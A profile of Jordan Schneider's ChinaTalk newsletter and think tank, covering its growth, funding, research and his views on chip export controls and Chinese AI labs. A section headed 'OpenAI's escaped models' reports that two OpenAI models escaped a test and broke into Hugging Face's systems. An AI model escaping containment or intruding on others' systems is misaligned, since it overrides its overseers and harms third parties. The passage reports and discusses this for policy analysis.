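In 2024 ChinaTalk hired its first full-time analyst, Angela Shen, who wrote about biotechnology and robots. While Schneider was on leave that autumn, the others kept publishing, which he took as proof that ChinaTalk was "not a one-man band anymore". From July, Will Chu and lead editor Lily Ottinger made nearly a dozen scripted YouTube videos, work that Schneider had decided against in 2021.

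The team's best-timed work was on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company little known abroad until its R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. ChinaTalk had already published a translated interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a good deal of analysis. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson wrote that reading this work could have earned a lot of money for someone trading on the panic. Richardson was reviewing grants for Manifund, which had an interest in finding its money well spent, but the dates of the coverage support the praise.

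That same month Schneider announced that he would build a "ChinaTalk Institute" into a full think tank. His model was the Institute for Progress, a Washington group that publishes much of its research online. By ChinaTalk's count, perhaps three people were then writing full time in English about China's AI industry. He had two full-time employees and wanted at least five by the middle of the year.

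ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, from the end of 2025, names four analysts who had joined: Ottinger, Zhang, Nick Corvino and Aqib Zakaria. Schneider described the year as a test of whether he wanted to run a research team or carry on as an "extended Ezra Klein cosplay", podcasting and writing when he felt like it. He chose the team, and said funding was preventing him from hiring more people. In his July 2026 conversation with Mallaby, he called ChinaTalk "a little think tank" with about five researchers.

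ChinaTalk's research now goes well beyond translating popular articles. In early 2026 Zakaria estimated how much computing power China has for AI by adding up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and rented Western cloud capacity. Corvino estimated it separately from the demand side. ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026) puts the result at the equivalent of 2.7 to 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly an eighth of the world's total. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but the colleagues published a day apart and could have known each other's answers. Zilan Qian, another ChinaTalk writer, found Chinese companies reselling access to Anthropic's Claude models through entities in Singapore at a 90% discount and using the customers' conversations to train Chinese models.

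Access to China has improved a little too. By late 2023 Schneider had said on the podcast that it was basically impossible to get guests who lived on the mainland. In November 2025, ChinaTalk published an interview by Schneider, Zhang and Ottinger with Zixuan Li about the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and Ottinger later spent ten days touring Chinese AI labs. AI companies that want foreign customers probably have more reason to talk than academics do.

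### The audience

Schneider's own posts are the source for nearly all the audience figures.

| Date | Newsletter subscribers | Output for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 20,000 | |
| End of 2023 | 30,000 | Over 80 episodes, 145 newsletters |
| January 2025 | 50,000 | |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 | About 100 episodes, over 150 newsletters |
| Mid-2026 | 75,000 | |

These are mostly free subscriptions. Schneider wrote that the newsletter grew 60% in 2025 to reach 65,000, which implies a start of about 41,000. But he had announced 50,000 that January, and growth from there was 30%. He may have measured from some months earlier, since ChinaTalk cited "over 40,000 weekly readers" in a 2024 job advertisement, *China + AI Analyst*.

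The podcast has grown much less than the newsletter. A typical episode had about 10,000 downloads in 2021. At the end of 2025 Schneider put the figure at 10,000 to 15,000, including YouTube. He was making many more episodes, so total listening rose, but most of the new audience has come through the newsletter.

### Who pays

Advertising and subscriptions haven't been enough, so ChinaTalk depends on donors. In 2023 Schneider thanked Manifund and the Andrew Marshall Foundation, named after a long-serving Pentagon strategist. In January 2025 he named Emergent Ventures, Schmidt Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had also supported him through Manifund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* also lists Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving. It calls Manifund the first outside funder, but the Emergent Ventures grant came earlier, in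 2019.

Schneider wrote that other grantmakers had paid him nine months later than promised. Becker said funding was scarce because philanthropists were nervous about China, partly for political reasons and partly because they knew little about it. Becker added that people worried about AI risk avoided anything that looked like encouraging a race. Schneider had also started looking for donors late because he had hoped to live on subscriptions.

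In August 2026 Schneider used a new grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk formerly called Open Philanthropy, to hire and to run a contest with $50,000 in prizes. ChinaTalk offered entry-level researchers at least $100,000 a year and let them live anywhere except mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Five such salaries would total at least $500,000 a year, about fourteen times ChinaTalk's entire 2023 budget.

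Schneider says he accepts only unrestricted funding, money not tied to a particular project. His reason is more about speed than independence. Think tanks' funders usually expect long reports and small events, and he thinks a long report on Chinese technology won't matter by the time it's written. The policy has limited how many people he can hire. It also seems to have exceptions, since Tarbell, which funds journalism about AI, gave a grant for Ottinger's 2026 article on AI in Chinese schools.

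Several of ChinaTalk's donors want to reduce the risks from AI, and ChinaTalk covers AI policy. It also covers Anthropic, where Hubinger works, though Schneider thanked Hubinger as an individual. ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* for 2025 lists interviews with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra. In 2026, ChinaTalk published a discussion of a private letter in which the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic model. Donors who give unrestricted grants can't use them to commission coverage, but ChinaTalk can still hope that those donors will give again.

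Advertising raises a similar issue. When the newsletter had just over 35,000 free subscribers, Schneider's web page introducing ChinaTalk offered advertisers jointly produced sponsored content and "paid interviews". Schneider is also an advisor at Renaissance Philanthropy.

### Reach and influence

At the end of 2025, Schneider compared ChinaTalk with much larger institutions. The second-largest think tank newsletter on Substack had 35,000 subscribers, a little over half his total. The Council on Foreign Relations, the Atlantic Council and Brookings each reported about 200,000 email subscribers after two decades of collecting addresses. He said the only foreign policy think tank podcast bigger than his was the Council's *The President's Inbox*.

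A mailing list a third the size of Brookings's is large for an organisation of about five people. The Substack ranking means less, because the big think tanks built their lists outside Substack. Schneider gives no listening figures for the other podcasts, so his claim to second place is hard to check. A subscriber count also doesn't show how many people read an issue or who they are.

Schneider has long argued that ChinaTalk's readers are influential. In his pitch to advertisers, he promised an audience of thousands of senior officials and business leaders, and said that "ChinaTalk readers quite literally write the policies" on China. There is decent evidence that some powerful people pay attention. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, endorsed ChinaTalk with the words "I like it" and came on the show after leaving office. Peter Harrell, who also worked in Biden's White House,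 said on a podcast that Schneider had helped experts explain complicated issues in a way senior policymakers could understand.

Officials can read a newsletter every week without changing what they do. In 2023, Becker asked Schneider for examples of policy wins or career changes that might not have happened without ChinaTalk. Schneider replied that he wasn't comfortable answering many of Becker's questions in public, but he offered potential funders a private list of the officials he had briefed over the previous year. Becker saw the list and found it impressive.

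## What Schneider has argued about AI, chips and war, 2022 to 2026

Schneider made his fullest argument about war in *War Between the US and China*, an essay he wrote in 2022 while he still had a day job. It was for Open Philanthropy, which was asking for ideas about new causes to support. His co-author Pradyumna Prasad, a blogger who had finished high school the year before, helped estimate what a war would cost. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had recently visited Taiwan, and Schneider thought US-China relations were at their worst since the Mao era.

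### A shortage of China experts

Schneider put the chance of a major war in the coming decades at perhaps 15%. He and Prasad modelled three non-nuclear scenarios for such a war.

| Type of war | Chance, if war breaks out | Life years lost | Loss of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, confined to Taiwan and East Asia | 65% | 104 million | 17% |
| Limited, but longer than 18 months | 25% or 30% | 1.2 billion | 26% |
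| Total mobilisation for years | 5% | 3.3 billion | 45% |

The losses include injuries, famine and extreme poverty as well as deaths in combat. Schneider called the numbers very rough. He gave a limited war a 30% chance but used 25% in the calculation, so his three probabilities add up to only 95%. Using 30% would raise the average loss from about 527 million life years to 585 million. The difference hardly affects his argument, since either loss would be appalling.

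His more original point was that few people were working on the problem. By his count, roughly 700 people outside the US government did research on China that might inform American policy, and their salaries totaled about $70 million a year. Perhaps a dozen studied how the Communist Party's top leaders made decisions, and five worked on chip policy. Think tanks and similar employers had about 25 openings a year for people under 26. He wanted philanthropists to pay for junior jobs, a central collection of Chinese government documents and a proper survey of the field. His model was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had started with $55 million over five years.

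Schneider admitted that getting from better research to less war was the hardest step. He gave odds of 80% to 90% that philanthropists' research money could influence policy towards China, 75% to 90% that more money could improve the research, and 40% to 60% that how the world dealt with China could materially reduce the risk of war. If these steps are independent, multiplying the odds gives a 24% to 49% chance that the money could help at all, though one more researcher might still make almost no difference.

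He relied on history for the rest of his argument. He thought a better understanding of Hitler's aims, Japanese politics before Pearl Harbor and Vietnamese nationalism might have saved tens of millions of lives. The Hitler example is awkward in an essay about preventing war, because Schneider thought a firmer stand might have started the fighting before 1939, on better terms for the Allies. He was also asking for money for his own profession, and listed ChinaTalk among the newsletters trying to fill the gap.

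At the end of 2023, Schneider's editor, Ryan Hauser, asked him how ChinaTalk fitted into research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Schneider referred to the essay and said that "WWIII would really suck". He said that asking what could lead to war was the "driving ethos" of much of his work, according to ChinaTalk's transcript. When Hauser asked whether ChinaTalk was actively lowering the odds of doom, Schneider didn't claim that it was. He said he formed tentative views slowly and didn't want ChinaTalk "to be about my takes".

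By then he had published quite a few of them.

### Chips and diffusion in 2023

In July 2023, eleven days after Irene Zhang's report on trying to buy a banned A100, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed a way to catch smugglers. Sellers would register every controlled chip with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. Inspectors would then visit the registered owners of a random sample and ask to see the chips. The most worrying uses need thousands of chips running for weeks, so inspectors wouldn't have to find every missing one. Schneider, Fist and Heim estimated that 5,000 inspections a year, costing less than $5 million, would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling on that scale. The arithmetic is plausible, since if 2,000 out of four million chips had disappeared, 5,000 random checks would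 have about a 92% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

Schneider and his co-authors were more cautious about the cloud, where Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they couldn't buy. A blanket ban on Chinese customers "would be a mistake", they wrote, because the customers would go to providers outside the United States, which Washington had no viable way to control. American providers could at least watch what their customers were doing. They preferred identity checks like those at banks, with the strictest for anyone renting thousands of chips.

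On 29 August, Huawei released a phone with what was probably a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.) The chip was evidence against Schneider's suggestion at Rhodium that China's competitiveness in the most advanced chips might peak in 2021. His other prediction from that time was more accurate, since the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment, though both were slow to act. War on the Rocks noted that the Dutch rules would take effect almost a year after the agreement.

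In ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023), Schneider wrote that outsiders didn't know how many of SMIC's chips worked. He thought Washington could still stop China from making such chips at scale, for instance by banning foreign companies from servicing machines they had already sold there. That might leave the Chinese industry a decade or more behind, but it would also cost American firms revenue and research money, expose Apple and Tesla to retaliation, annoy allies and slow technological progress generally. He ended by asking whether overly loose or overly tight controls were riskier, but he seemed to lean towards tighter ones, writing that keeping the largest possible lead "may require more aggressive decoupling".

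In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, published about a week later, Schneider and Mittelsteadt put much less weight on keeping a lead. They argued that America shouldn't count on staying ahead in either models or chips. Researchers change employers, spies steal models, and open-source developers give their work to everyone. Chinese companies could smuggle or rent chips, and without tighter controls China was perhaps a year or two from making chips that could roughly compete with Nvidia's.

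Diffusion, or how widely companies, schools and government offices used AI, would matter instead. Schneider took the idea from Jeff Ding, whose research, he said, drove much of his own writing that year. Ding's main example is electricity, which took more than fifty years to transform manufacturing because owners had to rearrange their factories and workers had to learn new skills. Schneider and Mittelsteadt therefore wanted flexible technical education, AI tutoring and light regulation.

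They opposed licensing AI, citing research that licences rarely improve quality or safety. But that research is about licences for occupations such as hairdressing, so it is weak evidence about a technology that might help someone attack a power grid. They did support some safety spending, including protection for critical infrastructure and research on detecting AI-generated content, partly to prevent a public backlash.

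Their forecast about models has held up much better than the one about chips. Washington did tighten the controls in October 2023. In early 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that all the AI chips Chinese companies had designed and sold were equivalent to about 904,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 5% of the world's total.

### DeepSeek and the case against controls

Schneider remained unhappy with the controls as they grew. In December 2024, ChinaTalk compared the Biden administration's new chip controls to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which gave China a chance to replace each with its own.

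DeepSeek's success a month later looked to many people like proof that the controls had failed. In Unsupervised Learning's *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race, Key Policy Decisions* (2025), an interview from that December, Schneider described DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance as more like Silicon Valley start-ups than state projects, driven by private money and competition and held back by a shortage of compute. If he is right, a Chinese company can produce a brilliant model even while the controls are working.

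In August 2025 the Trump administration was letting Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier export limits. The H20 is slow at the calculations used in training, but its fast memory makes it very good at running finished models, which is where Schneider thinks China is weakest. In *EMERGENCY POD*, Schneider (2025) discussed the tradeoffs with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim, and whether selling advanced memory and chipmaking equipment might matter even more. He also criticised the administration's limits on foreign students that year, in keeping with the emphasis on research talent in "Labs over Fabs".

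The best argument against the controls is that they erode the dominance they depend on. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from CNAS, the think tank where Schneider is a fellow, makes this argument. The ban covers every buyer in China, even those with harmless commercial uses, as well as foreign-made chips that use American technology. If customers and suppliers find substitutes, Washington eventually has nothing left to withhold. In ChinaTalk's *AI Competition*, Schneider quoted a more commercial version of the argument from Pat Gelsinger of Intel. Gelsinger said that China accounted for 25% to 30% of semiconductor exports and that with a smaller market he would need to build fewer factories. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds that the 2025 rules also angered allies whom America needed as customers for its AI.

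In the same issue as Gelsinger's warning, Schneider ran a reply by Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies to the first of these complaints. Allen pointed out that earlier rules had barred only military buyers, and resellers inside China got the chips to the military anyway. This is a good reason for a nationwide ban, but it doesn't address Chinese substitutes. By ChinaTalk's own count, Chinese-designed chips now supply about half of the AI computing power located in China.

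### Ten to one, or six months

In a July 2026 conversation with Sebastian Mallaby, Schneider centered his argument on the hardware lead he had once warned against relying on. He said that after ChatGPT's release, Chinese models trailed American ones by 18 months, and that the gap then fell to nine, rose to twelve, and was now perhaps six. But he thought compute was more useful to watch. The rest of the world had 10 to 13 times as much as China, and he expected that to continue for five years, reasoning that analysts can count the chip factories and the machines inside them.

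These two measures can differ because developing a model takes much less compute than running it for millions of people. Chinese labs can also save on development by copying other people's methods, stealing a model's parameters or using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. These shortcuts don't help much with serving customers, since every answer uses chip time. A country could be six months behind in quality and far further behind in how much AI its companies, scientists and hackers can use.

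In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which Rhodium Group published a month later, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) also found a wide gap between the two measures. They rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in models, but rated the G7 group dominant in chips and cloud computing. They also rated China ahead in energy and dominant in raw materials and connected devices, so a country short of chips may have other advantages.

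Schneider's ratio seems too high for the compute that China can use. Earlier in the year, ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, which would still give everyone else a large lead of about six to one. Excluding the million or so that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the ratio to ten to one, but Schneider said his figure included cloud access. He may have had newer numbers, or been thinking mainly of future production.

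Mallaby also objected that American companies could run Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, on American clouds, so China's chip shortage wouldn't affect them. Schneider agreed that this was a serious threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their own models. But his point about compute applied to a ten-year assessment of the two countries.

### Why Chinese labs give their models away

Mallaby saw open-weight models as China's answer to the chip controls, a way to hurt American labs by giving away models almost as good as theirs. Schneider thought the strategy had emerged by accident. Early Chinese models weren't very good, and nobody abroad would have tried them if they hadn't been free. Xi Jinping adopted openness as a policy only later, and had just praised it in a speech at an AI conference.

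It isn't obvious how the Chinese labs will support themselves. Schneider called the revenues of Zhipu and MiniMax "truly pathetic" compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. For now the Chinese labs depend on money from Chinese investors, large technology companies and rich founders who find AI exciting. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng was raising billions while telling investors, in effect, not to bother him about products. Schneider didn't dismiss this approach, because Amazon and Tesla had also kept investors patient for years, and the Chinese state might fund the labs if it decided that open models served its interests.

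Kuaishou, where Schneider used to work, makes Kling, one of the best video-generating models. He said he had been about the third foreigner among its 3,000 staff. He said the company assigned him to work on Brazil, although he spoke no Portuguese, and he spent his time recording podcasts until it found out.

Mallaby compared Xi's plan to the Belt and Road, China's programme of building roads and ports abroad. Schneider found the comparison odd because anyone who has downloaded a model can modify it or switch to another, whereas a port ties a country to Chinese trade and a Huawei phone network is hard to replace. He also argued that China can't spare the chips to build data centres for countries it wants to befriend, because the chips are worth more at home. And he saw little reason for a government that has stopped trusting America to trust China instead. Schneider may underestimate how much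 work companies put into building products around a particular model, but his basic point seems right.

### OpenAI's escaped models

That week OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By Schneider's account, Hugging Face thought the Chinese were responsible and called the FBI. He said the models could now do "really dramatic harm just on their own".

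The incident changed his mind about the labs. A week earlier, he said, he would have expected that if a model became too capable to control, they would move staff and chips to safety work on their own until they caught up. He now thought somebody would have to make them do it, and he doubted that the American government's testing centre, with about $10 million a year, or its British counterpart, with $50 million, could do so. He wondered whether the labs would take more care as public companies, and Mallaby guessed that such news might take 15% off OpenAI's share price.

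Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a self-regulatory body, which Mallaby thought the industry could fund without waiting for Congress. Schneider doubted the idea. He thought the regulator would tend to be too strict, because people would blame it for a disaster but not for progress that never happened. A two-month delay could cost a lab a lot of its market value, and stopping everyone at once would favour whoever was ahead. The threat to market value also weakens his hope for public companies, because the investors who would punish an escape would punish a delay too. He had opposed licensing AI in 2023 but now accepted that someone had to judge whether a model was safe. He said he had no great answer as to who that should be.

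Mallaby's main objection was about China. The Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to limit who could use their strongest models. Mallaby argued that slowing down made sense only if every country did it. If America slowed down alone, he said, Chinese models would become more dangerous while American defences did not improve.

Schneider replied that a lead is useful for defence, because the strongest models can find and fix flaws in software before weaker ones can exploit them. Mallaby pointed out that this was an argument for racing. Schneider said that Washington could also slow China through chip controls, sanctions, lawsuits or a ban on paying Chinese labs, though he conceded that it hadn't yet used everything available. He added that even with equally good models, Chinese state hackers would have at most a tenth as many chips to run them on.

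He also thought Beijing would probably change its mind on its own. He gave a 30% chance that safety techniques would improve enough to prevent serious incidents in China. Otherwise, he expected a Chinese model to do something like what OpenAI's had done, and the government to become alarmed, much as it had gone from dismissing Covid to locking down. An agreement would then be far easier.

This is a reasonable account of how governments change their minds, and the Trump administration had just changed its own after seeing Anthropic's Mythos model. But it requires an accident bad enough to frighten Beijing and mild enough for everyone to recover from. The chip shortage is also less reassuring when hackers can rent chips. Mallaby asked about biological weapons, since people in a shopping mall can't be patched like software, and Schneider said he didn't have a good answer. Mallaby was still "somewhat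 reassured".

### The cloud loophole

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued new rules on renting out American chips. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a businesswoman who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

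Schneider released an emergency episode the same day, called "BIS Finally Closes Loopholes!?". In his notes on Apple Podcasts, he cited ChinaTalk's estimate that the cloud loophole supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. The figure probably comes from the count earlier that year, in which rented chips made up 1.03 million of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 37%. ChinaTalk called this part of the count "the mother of all uncertainties" and gave a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. With everything else held constant, that range puts the share between a quarter and a half.

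It is also unclear how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk thought they were probably too far from China for large-scale training, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie's account is more convincing, because chips in the same building can train a model together however far away the engineers are. If Carnegie is right, the loophole mattered more than ChinaTalk's analysis implied.

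Carnegie described a second loophole, which lets Chinese companies rent from data centres inside the United States. Schneider and his guests discussed whether the new rule would just move the business from Malaysia to northern Virginia. In 2023 he had wanted to keep Chinese customers on American clouds, where providers could check on them. But he had also suggested using chip exports as leverage over foreign data centres. His support for closing the overseas route is therefore less of a reversal than it looks.

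In 2021 Schneider said he had no "agenda", which is hard to reconcile with his later policy proposals. He has proposed inspection schemes, and ChinaTalk has called for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, partly because its own estimates were so uncertain. He has criticised both Biden's controls and Trump's chip sales rather than follow a party line, and ChinaTalk published its code and its error ranges. But he wants tighter controls, and that preference affects whom listeners hear from. Both guests on the November episode had worked on Biden's National Security Council, and nobody represented Nvidia or the cloud companies.
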